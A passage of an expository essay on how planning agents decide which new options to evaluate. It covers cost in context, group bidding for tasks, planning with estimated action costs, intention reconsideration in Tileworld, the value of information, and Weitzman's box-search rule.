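The figures also depend on how much of the trip she has already settled. If she has to pay for a taxi whether or not she uses it, the lunch at the office adds no cost. If she already has a nonrefundable van ticket, she can take the van to the plane at no further cost, so the lunch adds the full €50 taxi fare. If she has firmly decided on the van, the lunch conflicts with her plans, and an agent built to Bratman and colleagues' design would normally discard that option without evaluating it.

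The standard theory could give the same answers with a decision table that has one row for catching the plane and another for catching the plane and attending the lunch. The flight adds the same value to both rows, so they differ by the benefit of the lunch minus its cost in context. The definition therefore agrees with the standard theory as long as the traveller keeps her existing plans. Its advantage is that she doesn't have to value the flight or anything else that the lunch leaves unchanged. But she still has to search for the cheapest plans, because both terms in the formula are costs of such plans.

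### Fitting the new plan to the old ones

She also has to check that the old and new plans are compatible. Pollack and her colleagues extended a method by the computer scientist Q. Yang, which lists the conflicts between two plans and looks for a set of changes that resolves them all. In the original method, plans specified only the order of their steps. The extended method can also handle clock times and durations, such as a task that takes one to two hours and must happen between two and five on Wednesday. It also finds any extra conditions the agent must accept for the plans to fit together, which Pollack calls forced constraints. In the airport example, the traveller would have to take a taxi if she attended the lunch at the office, and this constraint accounts for the €30.

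Pollack's group built these methods into a prototype assistant. She describes how it might work in a doctor's office. A staff member schedules a diagnostic test for 15 December, and the program adds a reminder to notify the patient on 13 December. If the test is too close to another that it might interfere with, the program suggests a different schedule. The program also lets a user commit to a goal before choosing how to reach it, and it can assess what a plan would cost given the user's other commitments. Pollack reports no measurements of how accurate these assessments were.

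Robots can save effort in the same way as the traveller at the airport hotel. *Partial Order Temporal Plan Merging for Mobile Robot Tasks*, by Mudrova, Lacerda and Hawes, describes a way to combine a robot's plans for independent tasks so that the robot can take advantage of what the tasks share, such as a location.

### Deciding before the calculation is finished

Finding the lowest-cost plan for a goal can take a very long time. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* compares this problem with that of weighing the utility of goals against the cost of reaching them. Both are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A finer analysis suggests that weighing goals against costs is the harder of the two.

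Often, however, the agent doesn't need an exact figure. Suppose the traveller hasn't looked up the fares and knows only that the van costs between €15 and €25 and the taxi between €40 and €60. If she attends the lunch at the office, the extra cost is smallest when the taxi is cheap and the van expensive: 40 − 25 = €15. It is largest when the taxi is expensive and the van cheap: 60 − 15 = €45. In general,

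L(*E* and *N*) − U(*E*) ≤ cost in context of *N* ≤ U(*E* and *N*) − L(*E*),

where L is a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest way to carry out the plans in brackets, and U is an upper bound. The agent can accept as soon as the benefit is above this interval and decline as soon as it is below.

Without looking anything up, the traveller can accept the lunch if she would meet an important client there and values it at €70, or decline if it is worth €10 to her.

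If the lunch is worth €32, she has to find out more. She learns that the taxi costs €50, which narrows the interval to between 50 − 25 = €25 and 50 − 15 = €35. Since €32 lies within that interval, she still can't tell whether to accept. She then learns that the van costs €20, so the lunch would cost her €30 in context and she should accept. Her enquiries have gained her at most €2, because the decision was difficult only to the extent that the benefit and the cost were close. If she had stopped after learning the taxi fare, she could have lost at most 35 − 32 = €3 by accepting and 32 − 25 = €7 by declining.

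The rule can make the interval wider than necessary because it treats the two terms as unrelated. The traveller pays the same van fare whether or not she goes to the lunch at the airport hotel. If she knows only that the fare is between €15 and €25, the rule puts the extra fare between −€10 and €10, although the extra fare is always zero. She should therefore leave out any expense that appears in both plans before she calculates the bounds.

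Horty and Pollack developed an anytime algorithm for evaluating options in context, which an agent can stop at any moment and still have a usable answer. An agent can do this with upper and lower bounds on the cost. Any complete plan gives an upper bound, because the cheapest plan can't cost more than one the agent has already found. To get a lower bound, the agent can ignore some difficulties, such as clashes in the timetable, because removing a difficulty never makes the cheapest plan more expensive. It can then look for better plans and put the difficulties back one by one. The interval between the bounds never widens, and the agent can stop when the option's benefit falls outside it or time runs out.

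Suppose the guest values Saturday's lunch at €50 more than a quiet day at home and has no other plans that affect the trip. She could take the train for €35 and pay a babysitter €60 to look after her son, so the trip will cost her at most €95. The cheapest fare is €20 by bus, so even with free childcare it will cost at least €20. Since €50 lies between these bounds, she can't yet tell whether the lunch is worth it. Then she remembers that her sister has offered to look after the boy for nothing. The trip will now cost at most €35, which is less than €50, so she can accept without checking whether the bus would get her there on time.

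### When a group has to decide

Hunsberger and Grosz (2000), in *A Combinatorial Auction for Collaborative Planning*, extend Horty and Pollack's problem to a group of agents who are offered payment for doing a job together within a certain period and must decide whether to commit to it. None of them knows all the plans the job might disturb, because each has commitments of its own and may not want to reveal them. The best arrangement for the group may also not be the best for any one member.

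Their example is laying a pipeline. They group the tasks into roles, and a single agent must do everything in a role. The digger digs the ditch and later fills it in, the welder prepares the pipe and welds it, and the loader lays the pipe and loads the junk. Planting grass is a separate role. Each agent checks its own schedule and bids for one or more roles, stating a price and any time constraints. In a sample bid, an agent offers to take the welding and grass-planting roles for $300 if the job is done between 3:30 and 7:30 p.m. and the pipe is prepared before 4:00.

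A program then looks for the cheapest combination of bids that fills every role exactly once. It works out the earliest and latest time each task could happen, given the order of the tasks and the limits in the bids. It rejects a combination if any task's earliest time is later than its latest. If the total of the chosen bids is below the payment, the group can take the job at a profit.

Suppose the payment is $700. Ann offers to weld and plant grass for $300 but can't weld until after six. Dan offers to be the loader for $200. Ben offers to dig and fill in the ditch for $150 if he can finish by five, and Carla offers to do the same at any time for $220. With Ben the job would cost $650, but the welding has to be done before the ditch is filled in, so the group can't use both his bid and Ann's. With Carla the job would cost $720, which is more than the payment, so the group should decline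 it. Ben's and Ann's other commitments have ruled out the cheaper arrangement, just as the lunch at the office ruled out the van.

Hunsberger and Grosz tested the search on randomly generated jobs and bids. In one experiment, they divided 40 tasks into six, eight or ten roles, with 50 bids each time. The search was much faster when there were fewer roles. It also tended to find a combination close to the cheapest quite early and to spend the remaining time on small improvements. A group can take advantage of this by committing as soon as it finds a combination that costs less than the payment, then looking for a cheaper one.

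They also varied how many time limits the bids contained. With 40 tasks in ten roles and between 20 and 90 bids, adding time limits made it much less likely that any combination of bids would work, though having more bids partly offset this. In runs with 30 tasks, eight roles and 75 bids, more limits made the cheapest combination more expensive but shortened the search, because fewer combinations were possible. Hunsberger and Grosz suggest that agents could first offer cheap bids with many time limits, which the program can check quickly, and offer more flexible and expensive ones only if those fail.

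The experiments show how to combine bids once agents have made them. A program drew the prices at random, between 10 and 20 per task, so no agent had to work out what a role would cost it. Hunsberger and Grosz leave that calculation for later and expect it to need reasoning similar to Horty and Pollack's. In their auction, each agent can consider only its own schedule, but every agent that bids still has to work out a role's cost in the context of its existing plans.

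### When every step takes time to price

The traveller can find out the taxi fare with one phone call, but a planning program may consider a huge number of steps, and finding the cost of each one takes time. Weiss and Kaminka (2022) study such problems in *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs*. A haulage company can roughly estimate the cost of a drive from the length of the road, improve the estimate by including the weight of the freight and the insurance, and improve it further with traffic data. A program that plans a robot's tasks may need to run a separate, slow calculation to find out whether the arm can make a certain movement and at what cost.

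In their model, each step has one or more estimators, procedures that return a lower and an upper bound on its cost. The *Technical Companion to Planning with Multiple Action-Cost Estimates*, a guide to the version that Weiss and Kaminka published in 2023, gives the example of driving from Toronto to Ottawa. A calculation that takes less than a millisecond gives a journey time of between 3 and 12 hours. One that takes 5 milliseconds narrows this to between 3.5 and 7 hours, and a query to an online map service, which takes 50 milliseconds, narrows it to between 4 and 5 hours.

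With such bounds, a planner can guarantee that a plan is close to the cheapest without knowing the exact cost of anything. Suppose the planner has found the plan with the lowest possible total when it adds up the lower bounds. The plan has three steps, which cost between 10 and 15, between 20 and 40, and exactly 5. The whole plan therefore costs between 35 and 60. No other plan has a lower total than 35, so even the cheapest plan must cost at least 35. This plan costs at most 60, so it costs at most 60 / 35 = 1.71 times as much as the cheapest. If a slower estimator puts the second step between 22 and 30, the total is between 37 and 50, and the ratio falls to 1.35, provided that no other plan now has a lower total than 37. Weiss and Kaminka state the general result as

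c(*π*) ≤ c* × η,

where c(*π*) is the true cost of the plan, c* is the cost of the cheapest plan, and η is the plan's upper bound divided by its lower bound.

Their algorithm, ASEC, is designed to reach a ratio chosen by the user with as few slow estimates as possible. It is based on A*, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route through a network. A* builds many partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an optimistic guess about the cost still to come. ASEC uses the lower bounds as the cost so far. Before adding a step, it calls the quickest estimator first and moves to a slower one only if the partial plan's ratio is still too high. It also stops calling estimators once the partial plan's lower bound is at least as high as that of another way to reach the same point.

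If ASEC reports that a plan meets the user's ratio, the guarantee holds. But it returns the first complete plan it finds, which may not meet the ratio even when another plan would have. It is certain to avoid this only if the estimators can bring each step within the ratio.

Weiss and Kaminka tested ASEC on 20 problems from planning competitions, to which they added artificial estimators. They compared it with a planner that calls every estimator for every step it considers. Even when the user demanded an exact answer and every step needed estimating, ASEC made only 62 percent as many slow calls as that planner. When a tenth of the steps needed estimating, it made 46 percent as many. Allowing a slightly higher ratio reduced the calls considerably further. They also tried planning with rough estimates first, refining one step of the resulting plan and starting the search again, but this was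 several orders of magnitude slower.

A further 4,800 tests left out some of the better estimators. ASEC then met a target ratio of 1.5 in 29 percent of cases and a target of 3.5 in 93 percent. When ASEC missed the target, a second procedure refined the steps of the plan it had found, if any estimators remained. With a target of 1.5, this procedure brought 29 percent of the plans it worked on within the target and made only 511 more slow calls, on top of about 133 million during the searches.

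They also planned deliveries among nine cities in Ontario, at a cost of $0.56 per kilometre and $0.50 per minute. The quick estimator assumed a speed of between 20 and 100 kilometres per hour, and the slow one used optimistic and pessimistic travel times from Google Maps. The Google estimates were too uncertain to guarantee a plan within 10 percent of the cheapest. To guarantee one within 20 percent, ASEC made 38 percent of the possible calls to the slow estimator. If each call took a millisecond, ASEC would take about 44 minutes, and a planner that makes every call would take nearly two hours.

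The Ontario saving of more than an hour would disappear if the planner stored the travel times it received. Weiss and Kaminka calculated the times from the number of calls to the map service, and the map has only 30 road segments, so most of the millions of calls were for travel times the planner had already received. With stored answers, it would need only a few dozen calls. Weiss and Kaminka acknowledge that storing answers should improve the results a good deal, and leave it to future work. ASEC should be more useful when most steps are different, as when a robot arm has to move around changing obstacles.

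The guarantee also depends on bounds that always contain the true cost. A neural network that predicts travel times from past data can't provide such bounds. Weiss and Kaminka suggest using a statistical measure of its error instead, which makes the guarantee approximate.

An agent could use ASEC to find the bounds it needs for a cost in context, but tight bounds on each total may still leave a wide range for the difference between them. Suppose the old and new plans together cost between 100 and 120, and the old plans alone cost between 80 and 96. In both cases the upper bound is 1.2 times the lower bound, yet the new option could add as little as 100 − 96 = 4 or as much as 120 − 80 = 40. The agent would do better to spend its time on steps that appear in only one of the two plans.

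Weiss (2025), in *Graph Search and Automated Planning with Multiple Cost Estimators*, makes a similar point about choosing between paths. If a rough estimate shows that one path is worse than another, he writes, "there is little value in refining it further", but a better estimate may be essential when two paths look nearly equal. His thesis includes algorithms that find the path with the strongest guarantee and the highest lower bound that the estimators can support on the cost of the cheapest path. These algorithms compare ways of reaching a goal that the agent already has. To decide whether to adopt the goal, the agent has to compare the bounds with the benefit of reaching it, as the traveller did.

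### Benefits, timing and earlier commitments

Horty and Pollack assume that the agent knows the benefit of the new option, but the benefit may be as hard to work out as the cost. The traveller may have to find out who else is coming to the lunch before she can tell whether it is worth €25 or €70. The benefit can also depend on her existing plans. If she is having dinner with the same client that evening, the lunch will add less. Their reason for judging cost in context therefore applies to benefit too, but to judge the benefit in context she would have to put a value on the dinner, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

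The cost in context also leaves out the time it takes to calculate that cost. *Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning* (2020) describes an agent considering a bus that may leave before the agent finishes planning. By the time planning ends, any bounds the agent has calculated may be out of date.

An agent that considers options one at a time can also miss a good combination. Suppose the traveller could attend the lunch at the office, take an early afternoon call there, or do both. Each is worth €20 to her, and either would make her miss the van. If she considers them separately, each costs €30 in context, so she declines both. Together they are worth €40 and still cost €30, because she needs only one taxi.

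The method also takes the existing plans as given. Suppose the flight is worth €25 to the traveller after all expenses except getting to the airport, and the lunch at the office is worth €40. The lunch costs €30 in context, so she accepts it and takes a taxi to the airport, which leaves her 25 + 40 − 50 = €15 better off. If she had cancelled the flight and gone only to the lunch, she would have been €40 better off.

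Pollack's project also developed programs that monitor changes affecting the reasons behind a plan, including changes that would make a rejected alternative attractive. Such a program might alert the traveller that her flight had become less useful or that taxi fares had fallen. But the invitation changes neither, so she would have to reconsider the flight because of the lunch to see that she should cancel it. An agent that reconsidered all its plans whenever an invitation arrived would lose much of the time that having plans saves.

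## Deciding which options to evaluate at all

The traveller would save more time if she could turn down some invitations without evaluating them. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions are useful partly because they allow this. Once a person has decided to do something, she can normally ignore any option that would stop her from doing it.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of his flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He hasn't decided how to get to the airport, so he has a reason to think about cabs, buses and the afternoon limousine. But he is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine without considering its price or comfort, leaving only the cab and the bus to compare.

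He would lose this advantage if he kept asking himself whether to fly on Sunday. Changing the flight would also take a lot of thought, because he has fitted other plans around it and his spouse has arranged to meet him. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention even when one would reasonably have dropped it after reconsidering.

### From proposal to intention

Bratman and colleagues built this idea into their 1988 design for an artificial agent. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of methods for getting things done. It forms new intentions in five steps:

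1. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete unfinished plans. If the agent has decided to read a certain book today, it might propose going to the library or to a bookshop. It can leave this until later, but not so late that the plan would fail for lack of detail.
2. The opportunity analyzer proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, such as an unexpected chance to get something it wants or a threat it could avoid.
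3. The compatibility filter checks each proposed option against the agent's existing plans. Options that fit go on to deliberation.
4. The filter override checks the same options for signs of an important problem or opportunity. If an option conflicts with a plan but triggers the override, the agent reopens that part of the plan. If it conflicts and doesn't trigger the override, the agent drops it.
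5. In deliberation, the agent weighs the remaining options against each other and adds its choice to its plans. It may well decide to keep the plan that the override reopened.

The filter removes fewer options when plans are partial. An agent that plans to spend all its cash on lunch can still plan to buy a book, because it could pay by card. If it has already decided to pay for the book in cash, the two plans conflict.

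### How cheap the filter has to be

Bratman and colleagues insist that filtering must take little computation compared with deliberation, since its purpose is to save computation. We can work out how little. Suppose an agent has *n* options, takes time *d* to deliberate about each one and time *f* to filter it, and lets a share *s* of the options through to deliberation. Deliberating about everything takes *nd*, and filtering first takes *nf* + *snd*. Filtering therefore saves time only if

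*f* < (1 − *s*)*d*.

If an agent has 20 options and deliberates for ten minutes on each, it needs 200 minutes in total. If a filter takes one minute per option and lets one in five through, the total falls to 60 minutes, with 20 spent filtering and 40 deliberating on the four remaining options. If the filter takes eight minutes per option, the total is 160 + 40 = 200 minutes, so the agent saves nothing even though filtering an option is still quicker than deliberating on it.

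An agent can reduce the computation its filter needs by checking only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. Fast algorithms exist for many problems of this kind. Bratman and colleagues also allow for rougher filters that make mistakes. A "leaky" filter sometimes lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one sometimes blocks options that are compatible with them.

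The override must also take little computation, so it can't predict perfectly what the agent would decide after deliberating. As Bratman and colleagues point out, an agent that reopened its plans only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well adopt the new option without deliberating.

They illustrate the resulting errors with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a video display by replacing its picture tube, but on arrival it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Rosie reconsiders, turns the contrast up and saves the cost of a tube. In another case, Rosie finds that it could repair the old tube. Comparing repair with replacement is complicated, and repair turns out to be only slightly better, so Rosie would have done better to replace the tube and move on to its next job.

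Rosie can also lose by not reconsidering. Suppose it finds a slightly better spare tube at the site but fits the one it brought without stopping to compare them. This is a mistake if the comparison would have been easy, but the right choice if it would have kept Rosie from important work.

Reconsidering a plan sometimes wastes time, and keeping to it sometimes means missing a better option. A designer can make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common. When tubes are expensive, it may be sensible for Rosie to reconsider whenever another solution turns up. When the available tubes differ little, it may be better for Rosie to use the one it brought.

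### Reconsidering by habit

People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habit, and that a habit is reasonable if it can be expected to serve a person's desires well enough in the long run. A habit can serve those desires by saving thought, but also in other ways. For example, friends will be more willing to make lunch plans with a man who seldom goes back on them.

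A good habit can still lead to a bad choice in a particular case. Bratman says that if it is obvious to a person that she would do better to reopen a decision, she must reopen it, unless she has reason to distrust her judgement. If she kept to the decision anyway, she would be following the habit for its own sake.

The philosopher Edward McClennen disagrees, using a puzzle devised by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she really intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her sick but not kill her. She would get the money in the morning, before she has to drink. McClennen argues that she should adopt a policy of carrying out such intentions, because only someone who would drink the toxin can get the money. Bratman replies that by the afternoon she knows she has nothing to gain from drinking.

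His reply is convincing about saving thought, because she doesn't need to work anything out to see that she shouldn't drink the toxin. He accepts that a machine may be different. Its designers can give it whichever policy works best overall, and that could be McClennen's.

### Tests in Tileworld

Bratman and colleagues didn't specify what should trigger the override. In 1990, Pollack and Ringuette tested one answer in a simulation called Tileworld, which Cariani describes in detail. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles, pushing tiles into holes. It scores points for each hole it fills completely, and new holes keep appearing at random. The task is a simplified version of a robot's job of delivering messages around an office.

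The agent can deliberate by choosing the hole with the most points, or by calculating what Pollack and Ringuette call a hole's likely value:

LV(*h*) = score(*h*) / (dist(*a*, *h*) + Σ 2 × dist(*h*, *t*)),

where dist(*a*, *h*) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and the sum runs over the tiles *t* needed to fill it. The factor of 2 allows for going to the tile and back.

The agent normally ignores other holes while it is trying to fill one. The override makes it deliberate again if another hole is worth over *v* points more than the current one. The experimenter chooses *v*, and can make it negative so that the agent also considers less valuable holes.

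Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole, *v* is 1, and three other holes appear. Each hole needs one tile.

| Hole | Steps from agent | Steps from hole to tile | Likely value | Triggers the override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (current) | 6 | 2 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 | |
| 7 points | 16 | 6 | 7 / 28 = 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 points | 2 | 1 | 4 / 4 = 1 | No |
| 6 points | 4 | 1 | 6 / 6 = 1 | No |

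The agent deliberates about the 7-point hole, which is worse than its current one, and misses two holes that are twice as good. If it deliberated by comparing points alone, an override with *v* set to 0 would always predict its decision correctly. But deliberating would then take as little effort as filtering, so the agent wouldn't need a filter.

In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version of Tileworld to study how often an agent should reconsider. They compared agents that reconsidered at every clock tick, after a fixed number of ticks, or only after finishing a plan. Cariani reports that the agents that never interrupted a plan did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while those that constantly reconsidered did best when it changed very fast.

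*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* compares the two extremes, an agent that never interrupts a plan and one that constantly reconsiders, on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. An agent filled a hole by reaching it, and every hole was worth 10 points. Schut and Wooldridge ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and varied the speed of the world's clock from 1 to 80 times the speed of the agent's. When planning took no time, the agent that never interrupted a plan did better up to a speed of about 28, and the one that constantly reconsidered did better at higher speeds. A hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, so at a speed of 28 an agent had time for about 9 to 34 moves before the hole disappeared.

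Planning took no time in these trials, so time saved on planning can't explain why not reconsidering worked better in a slow world. Schut and Wooldridge say only that the result agrees with the intuition that sticking to a plan is best when little is likely to change. When planning took four time steps, the agent that constantly reconsidered suffered most, because it made a new plan after every move.

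### Choosing between acting and deliberating

Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent to adjust, while running, how often it reconsiders. They treat this as a problem of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to think about and when to stop. Their paper *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* illustrates the idea with chess. A player reasons about which opening move to make, but can also reason about whether the choice is worth thinking about.

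Their method adapts work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action an agent can take. At each moment, the agent can carry out the next step of its plan or deliberate. It estimates the value of each and deliberates only if deliberating looks better. It can't know beforehand what deliberation would lead to, so it has to rely on what it knows about how the world tends to change.

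In Tileworld, the agent carries on with its plan if

distance to the intended hole < average distance to all cells / estimated number of new holes,

where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 steps and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared, the right-hand side is 5. The agent carries on if its hole is 4 steps away and deliberates if it is 7 steps away. The more holes have appeared, the more likely it is that one of them is closer than the hole it is heading for. The agent doesn't have to find out where they are, because it estimates their number from how fast the world changes.

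When planning took no time, this agent did better than both of the others at every speed. When planning took four steps, it scored about as well as the agent that never interrupted a plan, but made far fewer moves.

The agent also interrupted its plans sooner when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world can change more during a longer planning period. But an agent also has a reason to plan less often when each plan takes longer to make. Their general model subtracts a penalty for deliberation time, but the Tileworld rule omits it, so the agent responds only to the reason for replanning sooner.

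Cariani objects that the rule leaves out other relevant factors, such as how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are. In Schut and Wooldridge's tests, all the holes had the same value, so leaving out points did no harm. But if a 50-point hole appeared among 10-point ones, the agent would be no more likely to reconsider than if another 10-point hole had appeared. Cariani also doubts that this should count as metareasoning, since the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings, but that is mostly a dispute about a label and doesn't affect how well the rule works.

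### Comparing one feature at a time

Cariani wants an override that works for any task, not just Tileworld. He rejects replacing points with overall desirability, which would have the agent reconsider when a new option is sufficiently more desirable than its current one. His reason is that working out overall desirability takes effort, even in Tileworld. An agent that did this work before deciding whether to deliberate would already have done most of the deliberating.

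His alternative is to compare individual features that the agent knows already or can estimate reliably at almost no cost. An option triggers the override if, for at least one such feature *i*,

*d*ᵢ(new option) − *d*ᵢ(current option) > τᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ measures how good the option is in that respect and τᵢ is the threshold for that feature. In Cariani's example, an agent intends to fill a 5-point hole when a 7-point hole appears. The new hole is worth 2 points more, so the agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 2. It doesn't have to work out a route or look for tiles first.

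Pollack and Ringuette's override is a special case that uses only points. Suppose the agent in the table also reconsiders when a hole is more than 3 steps nearer than its current one. It will then notice the 4-point hole, which is 4 steps nearer, but still miss the 6-point hole, which is only 1 point better and 2 steps nearer.

In this case, the agent could do better by adding the features together. If it counts 1 for each extra point and 1 for each step nearer, the 6-point hole scores 1 + 2 = 3, the 4-point hole −1 + 4 = 3, and the 7-point hole 2 − 10 = −8. With a threshold of 2, it considers only the two good holes. This takes hardly more effort than comparing the features separately, so Cariani's objection to using overall desirability doesn't apply to such a rough total. However, someone has to choose the weights, and weights that suit one task may not suit another.

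### What a cheap filter misses

An override can also fail because nobody included the feature that matters. Cariani imagines a Tileworld agent whose goal is to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 99 points and is on its way to a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears close by. An agent that compares only points will ignore the new hole, although it could finish sooner by filling it. Cariani proposes counting progress towards 100 points as a separate feature, which works if the designer thinks of it beforehand.

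Other options are valuable for reasons that take effort to discover. Cariani excludes such reasons from the override because an agent that investigated them would lose the benefit of settled plans. An option's cost in context is usually such a reason, since the agent has to do some planning to find it. If the traveller has already arranged lunch with a colleague, she may dismiss the lunch at the airport hotel before realizing that it would add nothing to her fare.

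Cariani's formal version also excludes some options that don't conflict with any of the agent's plans. It lets the agent consider an option only if the option helps carry out an existing plan or improves on something the agent has already decided. If a woman has no plans for Saturday evening and a friend offers her a concert ticket, going to the concert does neither, so it is excluded. Cariani expects the agent to take up new questions in the ordinary course of deliberation, but he doesn't explain what would lead the agent to ask what to do on Saturday. In the 1988 design, the opportunity analyzer could propose the concert, and the compatibility filter would let it through.

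An agent can easily notice when its filter lets too much through, because it keeps deliberating and then sticking to its plans. It has more trouble noticing that it has missed a good option, since it never evaluates the options it drops. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. But the agent would first have to find out about those opportunities. The Tileworld experimenters could measure such losses from outside. Schut and Wooldridge, for example, divided each agent's score by the score it could in principle have achieved.

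An agent without such an observer could evaluate a random sample of the options it would normally drop, much as the agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory keep testing hypotheses they reject. Suppose it drops 1,000 options a year, evaluates 50 of them, and finds 2 that would have been worth the change of plan and the time spent deliberating. It can then estimate that it misses about 40 such options a year (2 / 50 × 1,000) and make its override more sensitive.

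Sampling works much less well for rare opportunities. If only one of the 1,000 options is valuable, the sample of 50 has a 95 percent chance of missing it, however valuable it is. An agent that knows an easily checked sign of such an opportunity, such as an unusually large payment, would do better to add that sign to the override.

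## Paying to inspect an option before choosing it

An agent that evaluates a sample of the options it would normally drop spends time to get information, and it can ask whether the information is worth the time. On one view, the agent can already answer this with expected-utility theory. It treats evaluating the sample as one of its possible acts, works out how good its choice would be after each result it might see, and evaluates the sample if the expected improvement outweighs the time spent.

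The guest who is worried about the railway line can add a row to her table for phoning the railway.

| | Line open (probability 0.8) | Line closed (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Decline | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Phone, then choose | 10 | 6 | 9.2, minus the cost of the call |

If she learns that the line will be open, she accepts, and if she learns that it will be closed, she stays at home. Without the call, the best she can do is 8, so the call is worth 9.2 − 8 = 1.2, and she should make it if it costs her less than that. In general, the value of information from an observation with possible results *e* is

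VOI = Σ p(*e*) maxₐ EU(*a* given *e*) − maxₐ EU(*a*), summing over all results *e*.

Information has value only if it could change what she does. If a Saturday at home had a utility of −1, she would accept whether the line was open or closed, and the call would be worth nothing.

### Why free information can't hurt, and when it can

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative. Whatever the guest hears from the railway, she can still do what she would have done without calling. Her best act after each answer is therefore at least as good as that one, and this also holds on average over the answers. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* adds that the value is positive if the information has any chance of affecting the decision. Skyrms found a version of the argument in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*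 (2024) points to another in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The proof requires that inspecting an option not change anything that affects the outcome. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which leaves it useless. The agent must also be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. A compulsive loser, who always picks the act he considers worst, could lose more with better information.

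The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates acts. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an act is better if it is evidence of a better outcome, and Skyrms shows that someone who follows this theory may refuse a free look. Suppose an experimenter has put a million dollars in a sealed box if she predicted that a man would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take a visible $1,000. Her predictions are usually right. The man intends to take only the sealed box, because doing so would be good evidence that the million is there. He declines to peek first because he would then take the $1,000 as well, whatever he saw, and that would be evidence that the box was empty.

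In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which looking makes a person worse off even by the standard theory. A woman can glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, but she can judge its position only to within one step either way. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If she doesn't look, each bet has a probability of 0.5 of winning, so she buys neither. If she looks when the hand is at 53, her evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. Wherever the hand points, looking leads her to buy the losing bet.

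She could avoid this by reasoning that the middle position must be right, but only if she knew exactly which three positions her evidence left open. Ahmed and Salow argue that a person can have evidence without knowing precisely what it is. Some epistemologists deny this, and if they are right, the case fails. The philosopher Wheeler reports that Bayesian lore attributes every apparent exception to a hidden cost of learning. That fits Costello's match, which he used up by testing it, but not the clock, where the woman loses her money on bets she makes afterwards.

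None of this affects the guest's call to the railway, since "open" and "closed" are easy to tell apart. *Can free evidence be bad* shows an exception more relevant to her. Good's theorem doesn't carry over to agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. If she has no definite probability for the line being open, she can't assume that free information is worth having.

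### Weitzman's boxes

One phone call is easy to evaluate, but if an agent can make several inspections, the value of each depends on what she would do next. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman solved an important case of this problem. A searcher, whom he calls Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize, and she knows the probability of every prize it might be. The prizes are independent, so she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. She can open boxes one at a time, in any order, at a known cost for each. When she stops, she keeps only the best prize she has found, or a sure fallback if she has one.

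Weitzman gives each box a reservation value *z*, the sure payoff at which she is indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. It satisfies

*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)],

where *c* is the cost of opening the box and *X* is the prize. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize would improve on a sure *z*.

Suppose a box contains 100 or 0 with equal probability and costs 10 to open. Its reservation value *z* satisfies 10 = 0.5 × (100 − *z*), so *z* = 80. If Pandora also has a sure 70, she should open the box. The average prize in it is only 50, but she can take the 70 if the box contains 0, so she expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 − 10 = 75. If opening the box costs 20, its reservation value falls to 60. Opening it would then bring her 65 on average, so she should take the 70.

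With several boxes, she follows two rules:

- If she opens a box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation value.
- She stops when the best prize she has is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

The stopping rule resembles satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard, but here the costs and probabilities determine the standard. She can calculate each box's reservation value without considering the other boxes.

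Weitzman proved that no strategy does better on average. He showed that if Pandora starts with any other box, she can do better by moving the box with the highest reservation value to the front. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl later found a more revealing proof, which Fu, Li and Liu (2022) reproduce in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. We can explain the idea with an imaginary backer who pays for every box Pandora opens. If she keeps a prize worth more than its box's reservation value, he takes the excess. By the definition of *z*, the excess averages *c*. The backer breaks even if she always keeps such prizes and loses money if she doesn't, so the deal can't make her worse off.

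With the backer, opening boxes is free, but a prize is never worth more to her than its reservation value. On average, she therefore can't get more than

E[max over boxes of min(*X*, *z*)],

counting any fallback as a box that is already open. Since the deal never hurts her, she can't beat this limit without the backer either. Weitzman's rules reach it. She always keeps a prize that exceeds its reservation value, because every closed box has a reservation value no higher, and the prize she keeps is also the best one after the backer's share. In the example, the box is worth 80 or 0 to her under the deal. With the sure 70, she gets 80 half the time and 70 half the time, which averages 75 as before.

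### Opening a worse box first

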